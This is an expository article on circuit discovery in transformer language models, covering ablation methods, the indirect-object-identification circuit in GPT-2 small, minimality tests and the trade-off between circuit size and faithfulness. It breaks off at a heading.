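# Minimality tests and the trade-off between size and faithfulness in discovered circuits

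## Circuits, ablation and the three criteria

A circuit in a neural network is a subset of the network's parts, or of the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine a trained network's internals to recover the algorithm it runs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that the connections between neurons contain algorithms people can understand. Much of the work since then has been on transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

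The whole network reproduces its own behaviour perfectly, so a circuit is interesting only if it leaves out parts of the network, which usually reduces accuracy. This raises the questions of whether every remaining part is needed and how to compare a search method that returns a small, less accurate circuit with one that returns a larger, more accurate circuit.

### A transformer as a graph

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Inside a transformer, each token of the input has a running vector, the residual stream, and two kinds of component work on it. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. An MLP layer (a multi-layer perceptron, which is a small conventional network) transforms the information at each position separately. Every component reads the current state of the stream and adds its own output to it, so the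 stream at any depth is a plain sum of everything written so far. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give a formula for this, which amounts to

$$x_i = e + \sum_{j<i} y_j, \qquad y_i = f_i(x_i),$$

where $e$ is the embedded input, $x_i$ is what component $i$ reads from the stream, $f_i$ is the computation it performs and $y_i$ is its output.

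That sum defines the graph. Each node is a component, and an edge from $j$ to $i$ is the term $y_j$ in the input of component $i$. Since the residual stream carries every output forward, a head in the second layer has an edge to the MLP in the ninth layer as well as to components in the next few layers.

Much circuit research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. It has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) also counts the token input and the final output, which brings the total to 158 nodes. There are far more edges, roughly 32,000, partly because each head reads the stream three times, as query, key and value, and researchers usually count these as separate inputs. The query and key determine which positions the head draws on, and the value determines what it takes from them.

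A circuit is then a subgraph. The researcher chooses how finely to divide the graph. A node can be a whole head, a head at one token position, or a single neuron, so a circuit's size means little unless we know which was used. A task may also have more than one circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as any sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and they found structurally different subgraphs that do the same computation.

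### The indirect object task

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). It suits circuit work because it has a simple solution, which is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes IOI among its four tasks because many people had already studied it.

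Wang and colleagues mainly measured performance by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a candidate token before converting scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's, here "Mary" minus "John", and it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences built from fifteen templates, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56; a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model scored the right name higher in 99.3% of cases, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, since many other words can follow "gave a drink to".

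The subtraction is useful in practice because it cancels the effect of any component that raises both answers equally, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. For example, a head that only makes names in general more likely doesn't affect the measurement.

### Running a circuit alone

A circuit cannot be run on its own, because its components depend on input from the rest of the model. Researchers therefore keep the whole model and ablate everything outside the circuit, which means replacing each outside component's output with an uninformative value so that the component no longer contributes. It is not obvious which values are uninformative. In the sentence about Mary and John, for example, suppose that at the final "to", one head adds to the stream a vector that favours "Mary".

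Zero ablation replaces that vector with zeros. This is the simplest choice, but it is somewhat arbitrary. Later components may depend on the head's average output as if it were a constant, in which case zeroing it disturbs them for reasons unrelated to Mary. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.

Mean ablation replaces the vector with its average over a set of reference sentences. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". The averaged vector isn't biased toward any name, but it retains whatever the reference sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. The choice of reference set matters because averaging over IOI sentences, which all repeat a name, would have preserved the information that there is a duplicate, which is half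 the task.

Counterfactual ablation, also known as interchange ablation, replaces the head's output with its value on a paired input that has a different correct answer. The paired input might be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John", so the head's vector now favours "John". Ablating every component this way makes the model give the paired input's answer. The argument for this method is that the head really produces the replacement value, whereas an average may not match any real output. Rai and colleagues illustrate this with a component whose outputs lie on a circle, so that their mean is at the centre, where no output falls.

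Researchers can also ablate either nodes or edges. Ablating a node replaces its output for every later component, while ablating an edge replaces it for only one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recommend edge ablation for any circuit specified as a set of edges, and this advice seems hard to dispute.

To ablate edges counterfactually, the researcher first runs the model on the paired sentence and stores every component's output. The researcher then runs the model on the original sentence, but at the input of each component $i$, replaces $y_j$ with the stored value $\tilde{y}_j$ wherever the edge from $j$ to $i$ is missing from the circuit. Information specific to the original sentence can therefore reach the output only along the circuit's edges, and the model's prediction on this second run is treated as the circuit's prediction.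 Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, evaluate subgraphs this way, as do Bhaskar and colleagues. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation instead. The field has therefore not settled on one method, even though the choice can raise or lower a circuit's score.

### Comparing the circuit with the model

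The logit difference compares only two tokens. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 70%, "John" 2% and "the" 28%, and a circuit gives them 35%, 1% and 64%. Both have the same logit difference, because "Mary" is 35 times as probable as "John" in each, but the most probable token changes from "Mary" in the full model to "the" in the circuit.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence registers such a change. For the model's probabilities $p$ and the circuit's probabilities $q$ it is

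$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

summed over all tokens $t$. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they part; in the invented case it comes to about 0.27 with natural logarithms. Conmy and colleagues average it over a set of sentences to judge a subgraph. The price of this breadth is that KL divergence also penalises a circuit for changes that have little to do with choosing between two names.

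Raw values of either measure are hard to compare across tasks, so researchers often rescale them. Mueller and colleagues define

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, with everything ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing beyond the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Khadka does the same for KL divergence, dividing by the divergence of the empty circuit and subtracting the result from 1.

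Sparsity measures a circuit's size relative to the model. It is the share of edges left out, $1 - |C|/|G|$, where $|C|$ is the number of edges in the circuit and $|G|$ the number in the model's whole graph. At 98% sparsity, a circuit in GPT-2 small keeps about 640 edges. Conmy and colleagues report one with 68 edges, a sparsity of 99.8%, for another task, completing a date range with a later year. In a large model, even a very sparse circuit can have many edges. Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits with 0.04% of CodeLlama-13B's 3.88 million edges, which still leaves around 1,550 to examine.

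### The 26 heads of the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, starting from the output and working backwards to the heads that influenced it. They ended with 26 attention heads in seven classes. In the example sentence the classes work like this:

- Previous-token heads (2) copy information about "John" to the token just after its first occurrence.
- Duplicate-token heads (3) act at the second "John" and signal where the name occurred before.
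- Induction heads (4) produce a similar signal by another route, using what the previous-token heads wrote.
- S-inhibition heads (4), with S for the subject "John", carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers' attention away from "John".
- Name movers (3) attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- Negative name movers (2) lower the score of the name they attend to.
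- Backup name movers (8) do the copying when the name movers are ablated.

The full model $M$ has an average logit difference of $F(M) = 3.56$. With all heads outside the circuit $C$ mean-ablated, the average logit difference $F(C)$ is 0.46 (13%) lower. The circuit therefore recovers 87% of the model's performance, though this figure is specific to this ablation method.

Wang and colleagues searched only the attention heads and left all twelve MLP layers running. When they knocked out every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning that the model favoured the wrong name. The 26 heads therefore reach 87% with substantial help from MLP layers that are not counted in the circuit's size.

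The target for recovery is 100%, and overshooting it is an error, just as falling short is. Without its two negative name movers, the circuit has a logit difference of 4.07, well above the full model's 3.56. It does the task better than the model by this measure, but that makes it a less accurate description of the model.

### Three criteria, and the pull of size

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria, which most later work has kept in some form. A circuit is faithful if it closely reproduces the full model's performance on the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated. It is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, including parts that act only when others fail. The circuit and the model should therefore still perform similarly when one removes the same parts from both. A circuit is minimal if it contains no unneeded parts. To test this,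 one removes a node, sometimes after removing others, and measures the change in performance.

The full model is trivially faithful and complete, as Miller and colleagues note, so only minimality gives a reason to remove anything. Minimality is different from small size, though Rai and colleagues note that some papers treat minimality and sparsity as the same thing. A circuit of fifty edges is not minimal if ten of them do nothing, while a circuit of five thousand may need every edge if the model spreads the computation that widely.

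Size matters in itself mostly because somebody has to read the circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which nearly all weights are zero, and used the number of edges in a circuit as their main numerical measure of how interpretable a model is. One of their circuits determines whether a string in Python code should close with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges (nodes here are single neurons and channels, which are much smaller units than heads), and the whole circuit fits in one diagram. An early MLP layer marks where the opening quotation mark is and which type it is, and a later attention head finds that position and copies the type to the end of the string.

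Even for circuits this small, Gao and colleagues needed roughly a researcher-day to interpret each one, and spent part of that time removing leftover nodes by hand. They found that a similarly small circuit for counting nested brackets averages over the text so far, and correctly predicted from this that the model would fail on longer lists. But they rightly call circuit size "only a proxy" for interpretability, since nine edges between obscure nodes could be harder to follow than thirty between clear ones.

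Researchers want a circuit that is both small and faithful, but these goals conflict. For example, three circuits for one task might differ as follows: P has 200 edges and recovers 80% of the model's performance, Q has 500 edges and recovers 93%, and R has 700 edges and recovers 90%. There is no reason to choose R, because Q is smaller and more faithful. The choice between P and Q depends on whether the researcher cares more about having a circuit that is easy to read or one that is close to the model. P and Q are on the frontier, the set of circuits for which no known alternative is both smaller and more faithful. A better search could change the frontier. If it found a circuit with 150 edges that recovers 85%, P would no longer be on it.

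## Testing whether each component is needed

Removing components one at a time to see whether performance changes is the obvious way to find unneeded ones in a circuit, but it fails when two components can do the same job. Suppose a model has components $a$ and $b$, which both copy the right name to the output, and the model succeeds as long as one of them works. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, the circuit $\{a, b\}$ scores 1. It still scores 1 if either component is removed, so by this method neither is needed, even though removing both lowers the score to 0.

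Wang and colleagues used a similar example to motivate a more careful test for their IOI circuit, which lets the researcher remove some other nodes before removing the one being tested. Once $b$ is gone, removing $a$ lowers the score from 1 to 0, which shows that $a$ contributes to it. They thought training was unlikely to produce perfect duplicates, but more likely to produce parts that overlap on a task as narrow as IOI. GPT-2 small did have overlapping parts. When they ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

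### The minimality score

To test a node $v$ in a circuit $C$, the researcher picks a set $K$ of other nodes in the circuit. With everything outside the circuit already mean-ablated, the researcher ablates $K$ too and measures the average logit difference, $F(C\setminus K)$. The researcher then ablates $v$ as well and measures again. The minimality score is the size of the change:

$$\bigl|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)\bigr|.$$

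$K$ can be empty, in which case this is the same as removing $v$ alone. Wang and colleagues call a circuit minimal if every node in it has a high score for at least one $K$.

The running text of their paper gives a different formula, $|F(C\setminus\{v\}) - F(C\setminus K)|$, which omits $K$ from the first term, apparently by mistake. This compares the circuit without $v$ to the circuit without $K$, and the difference can be large even if $v$ does nothing, because removing $K$ may do a lot of damage by itself. The caption to their plot of the scores gives the formula with $K$ in both terms, and the experiment uses that version.

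### Scores for the 26 heads

An appendix lists the chosen $K$ for each of the 26 heads, with the logit difference before and after removing the head. The table below shows seven of them. A head's name gives its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. The last column is the change divided by the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

| Head | Class | Removed first ($K$) | Before | After | Change |
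|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | nothing | 2.62 | 2.26 | −10% |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 9.9 and 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | +6% |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | the other three S-inhibition heads | 1.01 | 0.24 | −22% |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | the other negative name mover | 3.13 | 4.07 | +26% |
| 5.9 | Induction | both negative name movers | 4.07 | 3.33 | −21% |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | all other name movers, and the negative ones | 0.45 | 0.41 | −1% |
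| 9.0 | Backup name mover | all other name movers, and the negative ones | 0.45 | 0.41 | −1% |

For most heads, $K$ is the rest of the head's own class. For head 8.10, for example, $K$ is the other three S-inhibition heads. With those three removed, the circuit still has a logit difference of 1.01, and removing 8.10 as well eliminates most of it. The other three heads score 19%, 17% and 5% on the same test.

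Wang and colleagues treated the name movers differently, removing them one after another so that $K$ grew by one head each time. They removed head 9.9 first, so its row starts from the intact circuit. The intact circuit should have a logit difference of 3.10, which is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, but the appendix gives 2.62. That is 74% of the full model's value instead of 87%. Wang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, which may come from a different run or an earlier version of the circuit. The scores are differences between values in the same table, so they may well still hold, but relying on the exact percentages would be unwise.

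The duplicate-token heads show why $K$ matters in a real circuit. With all three removed, the logit difference is 0.60. Restoring head 0.1 alone adds 1.30, restoring head 0.10 alone adds 1.06, and restoring head 3.0 alone adds 0.45. If the heads acted independently, restoring all three would add 2.81. It actually adds 2.02, or 2.50 if the full circuit's true logit difference is 3.10. The heads' effects therefore overlap, and a researcher who removed one head while leaving the other two in place would tend to underestimate its contribution.

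The weakest results are for backup heads 11.9 and 9.0. A logit difference of 0.45 makes the right name about 1.57 times as probable as the wrong one, and removing either head lowers this ratio to about 1.51. Wang and colleagues say every head has a nontrivial impact, of at least 1%, and conclude that they did not interpret irrelevant nodes, though they concede that some heads contribute little. They also say that they chose the eight backup heads with an arbitrary cut-off (an effect above 2% after ablating the name movers), and that the exact choice doesn't significantly change the circuit's behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that each of the eight is needed.

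### The choice of K

For each head in a circuit of 26, the researcher can choose any of $2^{25}$ possible sets $K$, or about 33.5 million. Wang and colleagues mostly used a head's own class, but said that some heads needed "a more careful choice". For the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9, for example, they used the rest of the induction heads. For 5.9 and 5.8, which are also induction heads, they used the two negative name movers, which belong to a different stage of the circuit. Without those two, the circuit has a higher logit difference than the full model, so the test of 5.9 starts from a higher value and the head has more to contribute to.

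The defence is that minimality only requires a suitable $K$ to exist, so one example is enough, however the researcher found it. If removing head 5.9 changes the output after the negative name movers have been removed, then the head had some role in the computation, and anyone can repeat the measurement. Completeness is harder to establish because it must hold for every $K$, and researchers can only test a sample.

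This defence is correct, but the test it defends is rather weak. A high score shows only that a node has an effect in at least one of 33.5 million damaged versions of the circuit. A head with no real role in IOI might well reach 1% in one of them. Wang and colleagues scored only the heads in their circuit, so we can't tell how high other heads would have scored. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) provides such a baseline by comparing the effect of removing an edge from the circuit with the effect of removing a random edge that was added to it. Wang and colleagues' test also considers only one node at a time after fixing $K$, so a circuit can pass even if a whole group of its nodes could be removed without loss. For example, $\{a, b\}$ passes although $a$ alone is enough.

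### How large a score must be

The definition requires a high score but has no specific threshold. All 26 heads pass at a threshold of 1%. At 2%, two of the backups fail. At 5%, five heads fail, all of them backups, and at 10%, eleven fail, including two of the three name movers. The claim that the circuit is minimal therefore depends heavily on the choice of threshold.

It seems reasonable to reply that any cut-off would be arbitrary, and that readers can apply their own to the scores Wang and colleagues published. The individual scores are also more useful than the overall verdict. But a percentage depends on its denominator. The change of 0.04 for head 11.9 is 1% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, but 9% of the 0.45 that was left before the head was removed. The larger figure makes the head sound more useful than it is, because a circuit with a logit difference of 0.45 can barely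 do the task. The circuit is meant to explain what the full model does, so 3.56 is the better denominator.

### Heads that harm performance

Because the score is an absolute value, a head can pass even if removing it improves the circuit's performance on the task. The negative name movers should clearly pass, since they also lower the correct answer's score in the full model.

Head 9.6 is a name mover, so it should raise the logit of "Mary", but removing it after 9.9 and 10.0 increases the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. It passes the test with a score of 6%, even though the effect is in the opposite direction to its supposed role. Removing it may change the output of other heads. Wang and colleagues found that when they ablated all three name movers in the full model, the negative name movers had a weaker effect against the right answer, and the effect of head 10.7 even switched to being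 in its favour. If something similar happens here, the score for 9.6 partly measures changes in other heads.

The absolute value is a sensible way to test whether a head has any effect. But checking the explanation of what the head does also requires the sign, and discarding it hides the one name mover whose result doesn't fit that explanation.

Taking the absolute value of the total effect can also make an active head look inactive. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 0.5 through one part of its output and lowers it by 0.5 through another. Removing the whole head leaves the logit difference unchanged, so the head looks unneeded. If the researcher splits it into two nodes, each has a score of 0.5 and both are needed. The online post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes this kind of oddity, in which a circuit that isn't minimal becomes minimal when one divides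 its parts more finely.

### A fixed tolerance for symbolic regression

Van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, returned to removing one node at a time, but used a threshold set by the definition. They studied a transformer for symbolic regression, which takes numerical data and writes an equation to fit it. They used a search algorithm called PATCHES to investigate which heads and MLPs in the encoder, the part that reads the data, lead the model to write a particular operator, such as a sine. The search isolated 28 circuits.

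Their definition of minimality builds on their definition of faithfulness. A circuit is faithful if its performance is within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full model's. It is minimal if removing any single node leaves it at least $\delta$ away from the full model. In other words, the circuit needs every node to stay within the tolerance. They apply this to two measures of performance. One is functional, namely how often the right operator is among the model's top few choices, and the other is the operator's logit score. In the logit version,

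$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\bigl(M(x) - M_{C\downarrow c}(x)\bigr) \ge \delta \quad\text{for every node } c,$$

where $M(x)$ is the full model's score on input $x$, $M_{C\downarrow c}(x)$ is the circuit's score without node $c$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of test inputs. There is no absolute value here. If a faithful circuit contains a node that harms performance, removing it makes the left-hand side smaller, and the circuit fails. Under this rule a faithful IOI circuit could not keep its negative name movers. The functional version does use an absolute value, so the two versions can disagree about harmful nodes.

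This approach sets how high a score must be without the researcher having to choose $K$. But the closer the circuit's score is to the full model's, the more each node must contribute to pass. With a tolerance of $\delta = 0.10$, a node worth only 0.01 passes if the circuit scores 0.09 below the full model, but a node worth 0.08 fails if the circuit scores 0.01 below.

PATCHES probably produces circuits that perform close to a set performance threshold. It minimises the number of nodes plus a penalty that applies only when performance falls below that threshold, so exceeding the threshold does not improve the objective. Afterwards, van Breda and Acar try to remove further components iteratively, and report that this rarely makes the circuit smaller. They take this as a sign that PATCHES often finds minimal circuits without the extra step. One would also expect this result if the circuits had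 little performance to spare.

Removing one node at a time also brings back the problem of the redundant nodes $a$ and $b$. Under van Breda and Acar's definitions, $\{a, b\}$ is not minimal, since either node can be removed. Their completeness test ablates the circuit inside the full model and requires the behaviour to break down. $\{a\}$ fails this test because $b$ still produces the behaviour, and $\{b\}$ fails because $a$ does. The empty circuit isn't faithful, so no circuit for this simple model meets all three criteria. Wang and colleagues' test avoids this problem by allowing both nodes to count as necessary.

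### Small effects in an in-context learning circuit

In some circuits no single node has much effect. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how three models with three to four billion parameters learn arbitrary labels from a prompt. The prompt might contain twelve sentences, with "foo" after each pleasant one and "bar" after each complaint, and the model has to label a new sentence. Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label. For one-token labels, this equals the logit difference.

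In one of the models, Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao identified about ninety "reader" heads, which find the examples that match the new sentence and copy their labels. Ablating the most important reader lowered the margin by only 0.09, and the largest drop from ablating any single head was 0.14. But ablating twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. They conclude that no single reader is necessary, and describe the readers as a population instead of giving a minimal set. They note that Wang and colleagues' criterion is weaker, since a head can count as necessary even if removing it matters only after other heads have been removed, and say that they have not run that test.

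The disagreement about what counts as necessary is larger than it looks. Gao and Gao report a margin of 1.3 in their single-head experiments, so a drop of 0.09 is about 7%. The top reader would easily meet the 1% standard used for the IOI circuit, even with nothing else removed.

The conditional test would still be worth running, because small individual effects have two possible explanations. If the readers are interchangeable, each one's score should rise once the others are removed, as it does for $a$ and $b$. If each makes its own small contribution, its score should stay about the same whatever $K$ is. The drop of 0.74 for twenty readers averages 0.037 per head, which is compatible with the effects simply adding up. Another of their experiments also suggests that the readers are not copies of one another. Ablating seventeen of the twenty lowered the margin by 0.89 on prompts with rare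 words as labels, and multiplying the output of the remaining three by four recovered only about half the loss.

The evidence is less clear for the "brake" heads, which write against the most recently seen label, much as the negative name movers write against the name. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao ablated 288 heads one at a time. None changed the margin by more than 0.12, and 271 changed it by no more than 0.03. Yet ablating 24 brakes together, on a fresh set of prompts, raised the margin by 1.90. For the individual effects to add up to that, at least fourteen of the seventeen heads with effects above 0.03 would have to be brakes with effects at or near 0.12. This is possible, but it seems more likely that the brakes partly compensate for one another, in which case their scores would rise under a suitable $K$.

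Even without redundancy, individual scores can be a poor guide to what to remove. Gao and Gao found that no head in Qwen3-4B directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. A researcher who discarded every head with a small individual effect could discard the whole mechanism.

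## Stronger definitions of minimal and the cost of meeting them

Suppose a model adds up the outputs of three components. Component $A$ does the task perfectly by itself. The other two always output −1 and +1, so they cancel, and the full model scores 1. Zero-ablating just one of the constants leaves the other uncancelled, and the score falls to 0. Zero-ablating $A$ also reduces the score to 0. Every component therefore gets the highest possible minimality score, even with $K$ empty. But $A$ alone also scores 1, so the model could do without both constants.

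Niels and Iván devised this example for their post on circuit evaluation metrics. Both $\{A, -1, +1\}$ and $\{A\}$ meet all three of Wang and colleagues' criteria, although the first is three times the size of the second. Niels and Iván take this as a strong reason to test removing every subset of a circuit, not only each single node.

The example works only with zero ablation. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which would leave a component that always outputs −1 unchanged. But the cancelling components don't have to be constant. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a network in which three components, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, each output the input $x$, a number between 0 and 1. The network computes $v_1 - v_2 + v_3$, which equals $x$. Ablating any one component changes the result, but ablating $v_1$ and $v_2$ together does not, because the same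 constant, whether zero or the mean, replaces both and cancels out.

### Splitting and merging nodes

Splitting a node can make a non-minimal circuit minimal, as with the head in the previous section whose two effects cancel. If we treat the constants −1 and +1 as a single node $O$, ablating it never matters, but ablating either constant alone does. Niels and Iván object because a finer division should expose more unneeded parts, not hide them.

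They also describe a split meant to have the opposite effect. The model could first add −1 and +1 in a node $\Sigma$, then add the output of $\Sigma$ to $A$. Ablating $\Sigma$ removes both constants' influence at once, so the score doesn't change, and Niels and Iván conclude that $\Sigma$ fails the test. This is right if nothing else is missing, but Wang and colleagues' test lets the researcher remove −1 first. Then $\Sigma$ outputs +1 and the score is 0, and removing $\Sigma$ raises it to 1. So $\Sigma$ passes with the highest possible score, and the conditional test still counts all four nodes as necessary.

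A claim of minimality therefore applies only to one way of dividing the model into components. Even if each of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit has an effect, some edges between them or some parts of the heads may have none.

### Four strengths of minimality

Hadad and colleagues start from a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, which they write as $\Phi$. It might ask, for example, whether the KL divergence between circuit and model is below some threshold. They then define four strengths of minimality for a circuit that passes $\Phi$:

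- **Quasi-minimal:** the circuit has at least one component whose removal makes it fail.
- **Locally minimal:** removing any single component makes it fail.
- **Subset-minimal:** removing any set of components, of whatever size, makes it fail.
- **Cardinally minimal:** no faithful circuit anywhere in the model has fewer components.

The weakest of these definitions comes from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025). Each definition implies the ones above it, as long as the empty circuit fails $\Phi$. A subset-minimal circuit can still be larger than necessary, because a smaller circuit with different components might exist.

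Hadad and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a network that takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines six nodes by XOR. The XOR of several bits (written $\oplus$) is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so two identical bits cancel. The nodes are

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0.$$

Everything except $v_1$ cancels, so the network outputs $x_2$. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs $x_2$ for all four possible inputs.

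| Circuit | Why it outputs $x_2$ | Strongest definition it meets |
|---|---|---|
| $\{v_1, \dots, v_6\}$ | everything but $v_1$ cancels | quasi-minimal |
| $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$ | everything but $v_1$ cancels | locally minimal |
| $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ | $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel | locally minimal |
| $\{v_2, v_4\}$ | $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$ | subset-minimal |
| $\{v_1\}$ | $v_1$ is $x_2$ | cardinally minimal |

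The circuit $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$ is locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output. Without $v_2$, for example, the circuit outputs $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together, however, leaves the output unchanged. Hadad and colleagues mistakenly present this circuit as only quasi-minimal. The full set of six is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal, since removing $v_1$ breaks it but removing $v_6$ does not.

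With six nodes there are only 64 possible circuits, so we can check them all. Sixteen are faithful, and all sixteen are quasi-minimal. Eight are locally minimal, five are subset-minimal, and one is cardinally minimal. The locally minimal circuits have between one and five nodes, so knowing that a circuit is locally minimal gives little idea of how much smaller a faithful circuit could be.

Local minimality corresponds to Wang and colleagues' test with $K$ empty for every node. Their test is more lenient because a node that has no effect when $K$ is empty can still pass with another choice of $K$. For example, removing either node of the redundant pair $\{a, b\}$ from the previous section leaves the circuit faithful, so the circuit isn't even quasi-minimal, yet both nodes pass the conditional test. Conversely, the six-node XOR circuit is quasi-minimal but fails the conditional test, because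 $v_6$ has no effect regardless of which other nodes are missing. Van Breda and Acar's definition is a version of local minimality with a fixed tolerance.

The leniency is meant to let a circuit keep backup parts. A stronger definition ensures only that a circuit has less left to remove. If $\Phi$ measures only faithfulness, $\{a\}$ is minimal under the two strongest definitions and $\{a, b\}$ is not, although the model can use either node. A researcher who wants to keep both nodes could include completeness in $\Phi$. Then $\{a\}$ would fail, since ablating $a$ destroys the circuit but not the model, and $\{a, b\}$ would be cardinally minimal.

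### Greedy removal

The natural way to find a small circuit is to start with the whole model and try to remove components one by one. If the circuit would still pass $\Phi$ without a component, the search removes that component for good, and otherwise keeps it. ACDC, the automated search by Conmy and colleagues, follows this general pattern. Hadad and colleagues usually work from the output back towards the input.

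One pass over a model with $n$ components takes $n$ checks and guarantees only that the search passes through a quasi-minimal circuit at some point. The final circuit may not be locally minimal, because a component that the search had to keep early on may become removable after it removes others. Repeating the pass until it removes nothing more guarantees a locally minimal circuit. In the worst case, each pass removes a single component, which takes $n + (n-1) + \dots + 1$ checks, or about $n^2/2$.

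Establishing quasi-minimality alone takes far fewer checks. Adolfi and colleagues put the components in a list and use binary search to find how many they can remove from the front before the circuit fails. If the circuit still works without the first half, the search tries removing the first three quarters. Otherwise it tries the first quarter, and so on. This takes about $\log_2 n$ checks, and the next component in the list is then a breaking point. For the 158 nodes of GPT-2 small, the three methods need 8, 158, and at most 12,561 checks. For its 32,000 or so edges, they need 15, about 32,000, and up to about 512 million.

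The result of a fast search can be nearly useless. On the XOR network, with the nodes ordered from $v_1$ to $v_6$, binary search first tries removing $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, then $v_1$ alone. Both removals fail, so it returns the entire network after two checks. Greedy removal does slightly better by removing $v_6$, but it stops at $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$ regardless of the order or number of passes, because removing any one of the remaining nodes makes the output wrong.

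Hadad and colleagues make this failure arbitrarily large by adding more pairs of cancelling components to their network. With $m$ pairs, greedy removal keeps all $2m + 1$ hidden components when one would be enough. Checking directly for subset-minimality would catch this, but even for a given circuit it means trying every subset. For a circuit of 26 heads, that is about 67 million subsets, compared with 26 tests when removing one head at a time.

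### When greedy removal is enough

A faithfulness test is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single greedy pass produces a subset-minimal circuit when the test is monotonic.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the search returned a circuit $C$ with a smaller faithful circuit $C'$ inside it, and let $c$ be a component of $C$ that is not in $C'$. When the search considered removing $c$, the remaining components included all of $C'$. By monotonicity they formed a faithful circuit, so the search would have removed $c$. But $c$ is in $C$, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning shows that local minimality and subset-minimality are equivalent under a monotonic test, so $n$ checks are enough to establish subset-minimality, which might otherwise take an exponential number.

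Ordinary measures of faithfulness aren't monotonic. In the XOR network, $\{v_1\}$ is faithful but $\{v_1, v_2\}$ is not. The same thing can happen in a language model whenever components have opposing effects on the output. Suppose a circuit for IOI matches the model's logit difference of 3.56, and a researcher adds a name mover but not the negative name mover that offsets it in the full model. The logit difference may then rise well above 3.56, making the larger circuit less faithful. KL divergence has the same problem, since its target also depends on a balance between components.

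Hadad and colleagues propose a stricter test that is monotonic under certain conditions. The circuit must match the model, within a tolerance, for every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one. It must also do so for any values of the ablated components that those components could produce on inputs from a second region at least as large as the first. The idea is that adding a component to the circuit restores that component's real value, which was already one of the allowed replacements. Every case the larger circuit must satisfy is therefore one in which the smaller circuit already matched the model.

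This argument requires that any mixture of values from different inputs also be a possible replacement, which Hadad and colleagues state as an assumption. In a layered network, the values in the first layer determine those in the second. Suppose every combination of first-layer values from one image in the region and second-layer values from another occurred on some single image. Then the second layer would give the same output for every image in the region. The assumption therefore can't hold exactly in a layered network that responds to differences between those images. It is sufficient but not necessary for monotonicity, so the test may still be monotonic in practice, but the proof doesn't establish this.

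### Blocking sets

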